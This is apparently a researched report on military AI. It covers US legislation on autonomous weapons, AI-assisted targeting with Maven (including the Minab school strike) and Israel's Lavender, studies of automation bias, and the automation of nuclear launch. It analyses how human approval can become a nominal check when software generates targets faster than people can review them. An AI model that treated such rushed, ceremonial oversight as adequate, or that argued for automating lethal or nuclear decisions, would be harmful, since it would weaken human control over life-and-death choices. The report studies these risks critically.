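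The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft on 10 June that would set firmer rules. According to Liang, operators would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a register of failures and near misses, and could not let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

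The draft's most important change may be to turn the directive's review process into law, which would put the process beyond the authority of the Barrier Removal Board. The records would also help, because after a strike on the wrong building, investigators need them to tell whether the software made the mistake or an analyst gave it an old map.

The draft is less clear about jamming, which can cut a drone's link so that nobody can supervise it or take over. A strict reading would rule out the weapons that the war in Ukraine has made most attractive, while a loose one might count a commander's decision to launch as enough supervision.

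The committee would also make the operational test office responsible for checking that these weapons work against an enemy who adapts, just as the Pentagon proposes to cut the office's budget. The bill also provides for a robotics command whose commander would be the main operational tester of robotic and autonomous systems, according to PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation. The organisation that wants the weapons in service would then be evaluating them, which Congress created an independent test office to prevent.

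A draft from a House Armed Services subcommittee included sections on reporting AI incidents, updating the policy on autonomy and deploying AI models rapidly. Many members of Congress evidently want both faster adoption and a record of what goes wrong.

Neither version had become law by late 2026, for reasons that had little to do with AI. Senate Democrats blocked the bill on 14 July because they opposed the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. House leaders planned to attach a voter identification bill that had already stalled in the Senate (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026).

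The January strategy needed only Hegseth's signature, whereas the House's bill and the Senate committee's draft were still separate in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared them. Vincent reports that, as of 30 November, the officials building the Autonomous Warfare Command still planned to discuss its powers with Congress by the end of the year.

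### The case that delay is the greater danger

Delaying a weapon for more testing can lead to more deaths than using it with its faults. Suppose that drones kill 20 soldiers a month at a base, and that a new automatic gun would cut this to 10 but kill 3 people a month by mistake. With the gun, 13 people would die each month instead of 20, so six more months of testing would lead to 42 more deaths. Engineers could keep correcting the gun's faults while it was in use. A commander who waited would avoid blame for the gun's mistakes, even though more people would die.

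People also make terrible mistakes without AI. In August 2021, an American drone crew in Kabul followed a white car for hours, and analysts and commanders wrongly concluded that it carried a bomb. The strike killed ten civilians, including seven children. A fair test of targeting software would compare it with human decisions like this one. Human targeting staffs do not have to pass two senior reviews and an operational trial before they start work.

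Test ranges can also reproduce only the jammers and decoys that are already known, and Russia's change within weeks. Hegseth's strategy calls for giving operators AI, collecting their feedback within days and updating the software faster than the enemy can adapt. Ukraine's drone makers work in much the same way, and their weapons improved quickly.

Delay could also make war more likely. If China's leaders thought the United States would have few usable drones in the first weeks of a war over Taiwan, they might expect to lose less by attacking. The Senate Appropriations Committee shares the Pentagon's concern about slowness. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* concludes that American operations in 2026 exposed slow purchases of new technology and a slow response to the lessons of modern battlefields.

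This argument is strong for weapons like the gun, where the danger is immediate and mistakes show up quickly, but much weaker for rare disasters. Suppose the gun also had a 3 percent chance each month of shooting down an airliner with 300 people on board. That would add 9 expected deaths a month, for a total of 22, and the base would be better off without it. Yet the gun would have an 83 percent chance of going its first six months without hitting an airliner. If it did, the crew would probably conclude from experience that it was safe. Testers who flew aircraft-like targets past it might find the fault in a week.

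Learning from use also requires someone to collect the results. Under the directive, the operational test office sets the standards for gathering data after a weapon enters service, so cutting the office undermines one of the best arguments for moving fast. Testing is not clearly the main cause of delay, either. The appropriators also cite low munitions stocks and limited factory capacity, and Steckler found eight kinds of obstacle to American drones, only one of which was testing.

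### Whether rivalry is the cause

Some critics think talk of an arms race is mostly a way to get rid of rules at home. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, has argued since 2023 that technology companies cite competition with China to resist regulation. In the defence sector, these companies would gain contracts as well as lighter rules, and officials who already disliked a procedure would have a patriotic reason to drop it.

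The Department of War's strategy gives this view some support. It often refers to adversaries but never names China or Russia. Hegseth says the pace of innovation in American companies drives the race, and he wants the military to "build on its lead". The part on responsible AI attacks diversity policies and suppliers' restrictions, which have little to do with whether a drone can identify targets correctly.

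The timing also suggests that domestic politics played a part. China and Russia were already the main rivals in January 2023, when the Biden administration reissued the directive with its two senior reviews. Military AI advanced a great deal over the next three years, but the operational test office lost half its staff a few months after a new administration took power and began cutting jobs across the government.

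But rivalry is also a real motive, and if some officials use it as an excuse, the excuse persuades people only because the rivals are real. The Biden administration launched Replicator, its own rushed drone programme, largely because of China. Democrats wrote much of the Senate committee's text on autonomy, and Republicans accepted it in a bill that also encourages the use of autonomous weapons. Fear of falling behind probably explains why both parties want these weapons, but it does not explain why one administration treated testing as an obstacle while the other kept it as a requirement.

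### Britain and Australia

Britain and Australia worry about the same rivals as the United States, share intelligence with it and buy many of the same weapons. They are also parties to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that obliges states to review the legality of every new weapon. The United States never ratified it, so its legal reviews rest on the Pentagon's own policy.

In 2022 the British Ministry of Defence set out a loosely worded requirement for human involvement, but argued that constant supervision could be an unnecessary restriction, for example when a ship has to shoot down very fast missiles. Its detailed rules, JSP 936, issued in November 2024, require defence organisations to name senior officers responsible for AI and to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. At the international talks on autonomous weapons in 2019, Australia described its approach as a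 "system of control", with checks at every stage from design and testing to the rules for a particular mission and the review afterwards.

Neither country bans autonomous weapons, and their language about human involvement is about as flexible as America's. Britain is also in a hurry, and in its June 2025 defence review it promised more than £1 billion for a network that will connect sensors to weapons by 2027. But neither government is known to have told its forces to accept imperfect AI for the sake of speed. This suggests that rivalry with China and Russia does not by itself force a government to loosen its rules.

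The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because both countries rely on American protection. They lose less by waiting, and can let the Americans discover a weapon's faults first. They may come under more pressure to move fast from their ally than from their enemies. If British and American ships shared an air-defence network and the Americans let software open fire, a British captain who still approved each shot would be the slowest part of the network.

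## What human approval amounts to when AI proposes the targets

American and Israeli officials say that people, not software, decide whom their forces attack. But even if a person approves every strike, they control the decision only to the extent that they check the proposed target. A military can therefore hand decisions to software without changing any rule, by generating targets faster than its staff can examine them.

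### How approval turns into delegation

Suppose ten officers work an eight-hour shift. If software proposes 40 targets, they can spend two hours on each. If it proposes 400, they have 12 minutes for each, and if it proposes 4,000, they have 72 seconds. The rule that an officer must approve each strike is the same in all three cases. A proper check might take 30 minutes, because the officer has to open a recent image, find out who uses the building and ask an analyst about anything odd. Above 160 targets a shift, the officers cannot check every target this way, and the software's output starts to determine some of the decisions.

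Mistakes can then grow faster than the number of strikes. Suppose 5 percent of proposals are wrong, and officers with plenty of time catch 80 percent of the errors. Out of 100 proposals, one mistaken strike gets through. If the software makes 1,000 proposals and hurried officers catch only 20 percent of the errors, 40 get through. To bring mistaken strikes back to 1 percent of proposals, engineers would have to cut the software's error rate from 5 to 1.25 percent.

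A military could measure how well its reviewers catch errors by adding targets it knows are wrong to the queue and counting how many they reject. Neither the United States nor Israel has published such a figure.

Software also affects which targets people consider. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an October 2019 raid by American special forces on the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

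The commander made the decision, but it would not have arisen without the detection. One raid cannot show that Maven raised civilian deaths overall, though the article's title might suggest that it did. Shabibi argues more convincingly that there is no evidence Maven made targeting more accurate.

### Maven, from sensor to strike

Project Maven began in 2017, when analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small signs of a threat, according to Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*. Cameron Stanley is the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, and gave this account to a House subcommittee in May 2026. The program has since grown into the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds and more than 50,000 people use. Descriptions by Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, The Independent and Bloomberg, together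 with the military's published targeting procedure, suggest that a target passes through these steps:

1. Satellites, drones and intercepted communications supply the data.
2. Image-recognition software marks objects that might be targets, while the language model Claude helps staff get through large volumes of intelligence reports.
3. Maven shows the results on a single digital map. Staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems.
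4. An operator moves a possible target into a queue for review, and the software helps to rank it.
5. Staff check the target against intelligence databases, estimate the harm to civilians and complete a legal review.
6. A commander approves or rejects the strike, and a unit carries it out.
7. Analysts assess the damage, including whether the weapon hit what it was meant to hit.

Software has sped up finding and sorting targets more than the other steps. People still need time to check old intelligence and weigh civilian harm, so targets pile up at that stage. The military can add reviewers, let the targets wait or accept less thorough checks.

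Georgetown University's CSET reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. If everyone worked a 12-hour day and the team handled 1,000 targets that day, the larger staff could spend 24 working hours on each target and the smaller one about 14 minutes. Much of the difference was probably drudgery, such as copying coordinates from one screen to another. But people who handle a file sometimes notice something wrong in it, and a team of 20 has fewer chances to do so.

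Stanley told the subcommittee that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also said the time needed to coordinate targeting across the Middle East had fallen from weeks to hours, so the two figures presumably describe different stages. He gave no error rate with either figure, but concluded that the question was no longer whether the technology worked.

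### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. One person reviewing them all would have had 86 seconds per target, but seven people working in parallel around the clock would each have had about ten minutes. That would take 21 people in eight-hour shifts. Even if each target needed two hours of work, 83 people at a time could handle them all, or about 250 over three shifts.

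Staff can also do much of the checking before a war starts, because some targets, such as naval bases, stay in one place. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, described the assault on Iran as nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. The military had therefore carried out an attack roughly half as large without modern AI, by using a huge staff and preparing for months.

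The rate of strikes alone therefore does not show how well people reviewed the targets. Judging that requires knowing how many people checked them, when they did so and what the procedure required them to look at. The Pentagon has not published these details, and NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that leaders of the House defence committees did not know how the military was using AI in the war.

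The available evidence suggests reviewers were short of time. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a September Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. An order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February, and staff used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours. Erfan's newsletter is openly hostile to the administration, and the headline goes further than the text, which lists AI as one of several causes.

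### The school at Minab

At about 11:20 on the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and a neighbouring pharmacy in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, has identified 157 of the dead by name. They include 123 children, all 13 or younger. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, and Iranian state media initially gave higher figures.

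American responsibility is well established, although the administration has not formally accepted it. WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* reports that an American official told NPR a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. The school stood on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, which appear to have been the intended target.

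The Pentagon's full findings remain secret. The investigator submitted a report to Central Command in April, and in May Cooper said the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The Pentagon had still released nothing by 26 November, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The public therefore does not know who approved the strike, how long anyone looked at the target or what Maven showed them.

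### Old data, ignored warnings or trust in software

Officials have given reporters several explanations for the strike, and the best documented is that the intelligence was out of date. American databases had listed the whole compound as military for years, according to Erfan's summary, but by 2017 walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base. A satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. Neglect may explain why nobody caught the error later. According to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, the Defense Intelligence Agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China, and had not treated Iran's navy as a top priority.

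Outdated data can lead to disaster even without AI. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after planners relied on maps and databases that did not show the embassy's new location.

Other sources blame commanders who knew the data were old. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior officers bypassed database warnings about severely outdated intelligence for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says the alerts were part of the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets. If this is right, people knowingly took a risk, and it would be misleading to say that a machine decided for them.

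The evidence that staff relied too much on AI is thinner and mostly second-hand. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision, but did not claim to have seen the inquiry. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

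The accounts of the warnings are hard to reconcile, because in one version commanders overrode alerts and in the other the software raised none. Both could be true if the alerts appeared in a database but not on the screens of people using Maven. Or the sources may be protecting different offices.

If staff did expect Maven to catch old data, they had delegated a check that Palantir says was not the program's job. Such delegation is easy to miss because no one ordered it. The reviewers could assume the software had checked the file, while the company assumed the reviewers had. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for errors people missed. It may well save lives, but it also gives reviewers another reason to think somebody else has done the checking.

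More time might not have saved the school. Reviewers could have seen the football pitch well within ten minutes by opening the 2018 image, but even an hour spent on the database entry alone might have taught them nothing. Hegseth had cut the staff responsible for looking for civilians. According to Erfan, the civilian-harm team at Central Command had gone from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site.

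### Whether anyone checks afterwards

Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. AI that copies existing procedures can make the same error faster. In Lewis's view, whether a person or a machine decides matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards."

The first two stages of the damage assessment after Minab were complete within a week, according to Cohen, but by early July nobody had ordered the third, in which intelligence analysts review all the relevant evidence. Central Command also let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, while other commanders were still bombing Iran. An American official said that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that it took so long because the failures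 went back years. Cohen's other sources thought that both reviews could have run at once, and said that leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a similar assessment contradicted President Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and the director of the agency that produced it lost his job.

This weakens the argument that armed forces should field AI early and learn from using it. Stanley's statement to Congress eleven weeks after the strike gave figures for targets, users and data but did not mention Minab.

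On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI supports (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, but nobody speaking for the Pentagon or Palantir (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*). The hearing therefore could not settle what happened at Minab.

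One of the witnesses, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, later told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review each target. He also pointed out that when software does most of the work of combining intelligence, a single design flaw can affect a great many targets. Unlike a tired analyst, who makes one mistake at a time, a program that treats every old database entry as current repeats its mistake across the whole list.

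A law requiring human approval would not fix this by itself. An expert quoted by Oyer and O'Shaughnessy (2026) welcomed the Senate's draft defence bill but wanted more specific requirements so that oversight would be "meaningful rather than ceremonial."

### Lavender in Gaza

The earlier case is Lavender, an Israeli program that picked out people rather than places. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described it in *'Lavender'*, an article for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender scored Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war.

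Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. This check would catch a woman wrongly identified as a militant, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone.

According to Abraham's sources, about two weeks into the war army staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 percent of Lavender's identifications were correct. The army then approved its wide use. If the same error rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 of them were not militants. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not an estimate of wrongful deaths.

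The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to make sure it met the requirements of international law and Israeli orders. The army disputed what Lavender was for, but it described only the rules analysts were supposed to follow and did not say how long their checks took. Abraham's sources were anonymous and no outsider has audited their figures, although several of them described the same practice from direct experience.

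A more careful review was feasible. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the review would take about 6,200 hours, which 20 analysts working 12-hour days could finish in 26 days. Ten minutes might still be too little for a decision to kill someone, but the comparison suggests that the short reviews were a choice about staffing and urgency rather than an unavoidable result of using the software.

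Lavender comes closer than Minab to the definition of premature delegation, because there is some evidence of an earlier standard. Abraham's sources said that before the war, the army allowed a person's home to be bombed only if the target was a senior commander, and officers had to verify each target at length. The army then relaxed this standard under the pressure of war. Hamas had no comparable AI, so Israel was not trying to keep up with a rival's AI.

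### What experiments show about automation bias

Reviewers may accept a machine's proposal even when they have time to question it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Some then received a suggestion from a human analyst and others from an AI system, and both groups could change their answers.

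People's trust in the machine depended heavily on how much they knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Harder tasks and lower confidence also made people more willing to follow advice.

Horowitz and Kahn found too much trust in AI among people with a little experience of it, which is a concern for a military that is spreading AI quickly. Stanley reported that the Pentagon had trained more than 30,000 people through GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, equal to about 2.5 percent of the number who had used it. Some users will have learned about AI elsewhere, but those who have only briefly used a helpful tool have roughly the level of experience at which the overtrust appeared.

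Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested people under higher imagined stakes in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). More than 500 participants saw aerial pictures flash past, said from memory whether each target was an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave a randomly chosen answer. When it differed from theirs, participants usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, the level of chance. The researchers had shown them pictures of civilians hurt in drone strikes and asked them to take the task seriously. But the participants were students and members of the public, and the researchers gave them no evidence about the robot's reliability.

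An older, smaller experiment is much closer to Maven. In 2007 Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman had 18 people match enemy targets with friendly units in a simulated command post. Some versions of the software only organised the information, while others recommended a decision. Good recommendations saved time. But when the software was usually right, its occasional mistakes reduced people's accuracy more if it recommended a decision than if it only organised the information. This suggests that people can find a program's rare errors harder to catch when it is mostly reliable, and that reviewers do better with the underlying evidence than with a ranked list.

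There is less research on people who do this work for a living, and the best evidence about performance still comes from Hawley's work on Patriot crews. The extra trust that officers in Lushenko's research placed in supervised AI could backfire if the supervisor has 72 seconds per target. Trained targeting staff may be more sceptical than students, but they are also under orders, short of sleep and used to the software being right.

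### Whether a rival set the pace

The pace of the campaigns is a better explanation than fear of a faster enemy AI for why reviewers in both wars had so little time. Neither Iran nor Hamas could match its opponent's AI. In the Iran war, commanders wanted to hit as much as possible before Iranian forces could scatter or fire back. They had wanted the same in Iraq in 2003, long before talk of an AI race. Abraham's sources in Israel likewise described constant demands from their superiors for more targets.

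Haste has military value against a missile launcher that could drive away within the hour, but it is much harder to justify against a compound that had been in American databases for years. Surprise was a reason to strike the compound on the first day, but not to leave the checking until the last few days before the war. By July, Cooper had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, according to sources O'Connor cites. This suggests that the military could have spent longer on each target.

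Competition with stronger states was one reason the Pentagon funded the tools. Stanley listed deterring China among the aims of the Pentagon's AI strategy, and warned of China's spending on the energy and computers that AI needs. But the shortage of analysts that first prompted Maven arose in wars against insurgents and terrorists. According to Lyngaas, General Michael Kurilla, Cooper's predecessor, told an audience at Vanderbilt University that Central Command had built a system able to handle more than 1,000 targets a day. Once that capacity existed, a president could use it against any enemy, including a weak one.

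The Minab strike is therefore mainly evidence of what happens after a state has built fast targeting software for whatever reason, cut the staff who look for civilians and gone to war in a hurry. It is poor evidence that an AI race forces states to delegate too early. Rivalry may matter more in what comes next. Chinese and Russian planners may try to match the number of targets American forces struck, which they can see, without knowing how many of the strikes were mistakes.

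## AI in crisis command and nuclear launch

No government has said that it lets AI decide whether to start or escalate a war. The closest precedent for delegating such a decision under pressure from a rival is from the 1950s, when President Eisenhower gave American commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons.

### Eisenhower's predelegation

In the mid-1950s Eisenhower approved rules for using nuclear weapons to defend American territory from air attack. He approved much broader instructions in late 1959, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). These allowed a few top commanders to respond with nuclear weapons if Soviet forces attacked the United States or a major American force abroad and there was no time or no way to reach the president. Their authority lasted only until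 they could reach him or his successor.

Eisenhower worked for about two years on the wording of the instructions that authorized commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, as Burr (2001) recounts in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. He worried that an officer might assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", so the instructions listed the attacks that qualified and ruled out a nuclear response to minor clashes. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* added another safeguard by telling the commander to warn bomber crews that headquarters might call them back before they reached their targets, which is not possible with ballistic missiles.

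Even after two years of editing, the rule left a great deal to the judgement of commanders, who had to decide whether an attack was "major". For most attacks on forces abroad, the rule applied whether or not the enemy had used nuclear weapons. If Soviet tanks had overrun American troops in West Germany, the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war. To automate the rule, a programmer would have to set a numerical threshold for a "major" attack.

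Rivalry led Eisenhower to delegate authority to use nuclear weapons, since he feared a Soviet attack too fast for him to answer. He also believed that the Soviets would not knowingly destroy themselves, which made the risk seem tolerable. The case shows that a leader who cares intensely about control may still give it up for situations in which he expects to be dead or out of reach. But Eisenhower gave the authority to six or seven senior officers, and asked the Pentagon's second-ranking official to meet them to make sure they all understood the instructions the same way.

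### Perimeter

The Soviet Union later handed part of the same problem to machines. Its Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, did nothing until someone switched it on. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe what would have happened next:

1. Sensors for radiation, ground shocks and air pressure watched for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
2. If they detected one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the Soviet leadership.
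3. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders were too, and passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker.
4. The officer decided whether to launch.

Perimeter therefore automated the transfer of authority but left the launch to a person. It is less clear how much that person's judgement would have been worth. The officer would have been underground and cut off from the leadership, with a machine indicating that nuclear weapons had exploded. Like the reviewers in Gaza who had seconds to check a target, the officer would have had the formal right to refuse but little independent information for deciding whether to use it.

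The system may also have made the Soviet Union less hasty. A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow even a successful American strike has less reason to launch on a warning that could be wrong. This is the best argument for automating part of nuclear command, but it holds only if the sensors and the check on the link are reliable, and nobody outside Russia knows how well the Soviets tested them.

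### False alarms, and what a person added

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence command showed a large Soviet missile attack because software that simulated an attack for training had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, but officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced another false warning, and bomber crews started their engines. Officers grew suspicious because the missile counts on their screens kept changing and differed between headquarters. The fault recurred three days later.

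The best-known false alarm occurred on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite warning system alerted Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov to five incoming American missiles. According to an account published by the World Economic Forum (2018), technicians told him that they could not find the missiles on radar. He could not see why the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he reported a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

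In each case, people compared the alarm with something outside the faulty system. An engineer could program some of these checks. A modern language model would also identify five missiles as a strange opening attack. But an enemy would know that too, and might begin with five missiles because the other side would dismiss them.

Nuclear weapons must always work when a leader orders their use and must never go off otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because measures that help with one requirement usually hurt the other. Suppose each of two independent warning systems has a 90 percent chance of detecting a real attack and a 10 percent chance of giving a false alarm in a crisis. If a launch requires warnings from both, the chance of a false alarm falls to 1 percent, but the chance of detecting a real attack falls to 81 percent. If a warning from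 either is enough, those chances rise to 19 percent and 99 percent.

Better sensors would improve both figures, but a leader could not judge how far to believe an alarm from those figures alone. Suppose a system never misses an attack and gives one false alarm every ten years. If the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, only about 1 percent of its alarms will be real. If leaders think there is a 1 in 10 chance of an attack this week, an alarm this week is about 98 percent likely to be real. The sensor is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from a political estimate of the enemy's intentions.

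According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the Soviet Union also used a computer program, VRYAN, to assess the risk of an American first strike, but officials fed it mainly data that confirmed their fears. This bias contributed to a scare in late 1983, when the Soviets put nuclear forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. VRYAN did not launch any weapons, but officials are more likely to believe a false alarm when a program's output already makes an attack seem likely.

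### The case that no government will automate launch

Peter W. Singer, who writes about military technology, thinks that fears of AI launching nuclear weapons distract from more realistic dangers. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), he points out that there are no data from nuclear wars to train such a system on, and that nobody knows how to build AI that an enemy cannot fool with false inputs. The incentive to build one is also weak, because armies need AI to find a missile launcher that moves every hour, but most nuclear targets are large and planners chose them long ago.

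Singer's main argument is political. Elected leaders are too confident in their own judgement to hand the most important decision of their lives to AI, and voters would punish them if they tried. Authoritarian leaders are even more reluctant to share power. In China, Xi Jinping holds authority over nuclear weapons as chairman of the Central Military Commission. Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is weak evidence, because China would be unlikely to advertise such a project.

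The argument that leaders will keep launch decisions to themselves because they want control is convincing when the leader is alive, informed and able to give orders. It is weaker for the situations that worried Eisenhower and the designers of Perimeter, in which the leader might be dead or unable to give orders. A leader who would refuse to give up a decision they expect to make might still arrange for someone or something to make it after their death, and a leader obsessed with control might prefer a machine that follows instructions to a general who could ignore them.

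### Why a frightened state might do it anyway

A decapitating strike would kill the leaders who could order nuclear retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that a state that fears such a strike may automate launch to make sure it can retaliate. They think a state that is losing a conventional war may do the same, especially if AI speeds the war up. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also expect automated launch to appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Similarly, in the model by Stafford and colleagues, the trailing state gambles when its rival is about to win.

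Automating nuclear retaliation could be rational. Suppose a leader believes there is a 10 percent chance of a decapitating strike in a crisis. An automated system would cut this to 2 percent by making retaliation certain, but would add a 3 percent chance of an accidental launch, so the total risk would fall from 10 percent to 5. But if the real chance of a strike were 1 percent, a proportional cut would bring it down to 0.2 percent, and the system would raise the total risk from 1 percent to 3.2. The decision therefore depends on how likely the leader thinks a strike is.

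AI may increase fear of a disarming strike even if it makes such a strike no easier. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AI as capable as people at most tasks could not make a disarming strike reliable. The attacker could never rehearse it realistically, and the defender could use decoys and move its weapons unpredictably. Karl Mueller, another contributor, replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's technology, even if they are wrong.

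North Korea has come closest to announcing such a policy. A law it passed in September 2022 calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. The law does not specify whether machines or officers would carry out the strike. A state with these fears could instead hide its missiles, put them on submarines or authorize trusted officers in advance to launch them. Automation should appeal most to a government that cannot afford submarines and does not trust its officers.

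A government might also automate nuclear launch to intimidate its rivals. A threat against a nuclear-armed rival is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. In a game of chicken, a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see, because only the other driver can then swerve. A machine that would carry out the threat, and that leaders could not stop, might work in the same way.

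Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automating a nuclear threat makes it more effective, using more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. Everyone read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. Some read that an automated system would launch the attack, and others that people would. Automation made members of the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat, and made the politicians 9 points more willing to back down. But the politicians did not find the automated threat more believable, so it is unclear why they were more willing to back down.

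Survey respondents were told that the system existed. A real government could easily be bluffing, and would have to convince its enemies that the system existed without revealing how it worked. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War, so it evidently did not build the system to make opponents back down in a crisis.

### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made a statement of this kind. The table summarises those collected in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026).

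| State | Statement | Substance |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to a nuclear treaty conference, May 2026 | A person stays in the loop for informing and carrying out the president's decisions |
| Britain and France | Joint paper with the United States, August 2022 | Human control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on use |
| China | Joint statement of 2024; white paper of November 2025 | Human control over the decision; people bear ultimate responsibility |
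| Russia | Report to the same conference, 2026 | Human judgment plays a decisive role, overseen by the top leadership |
| India | Speech in Geneva, February 2026 | Decisions on nuclear weapons stay under human control |
| Pakistan | Comment to the United Nations | Supports the principle and urges others to adopt it |
| Israel and North Korea | None listed | |

One of the two states missing from these promises is North Korea, which perhaps has more reason than any other nuclear power to fear a disarming strike, and so the strongest incentive to automate.

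The American, British and French texts cover the information that reaches a leader, but the statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision. Perimeter would arguably have complied with that statement, because an officer in a bunker made the final choice. A system would arguably also comply if AI detected an attack, judged the enemy's intentions and recommended a response, and a president had four minutes to agree. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, found that states have no shared definition of human control.

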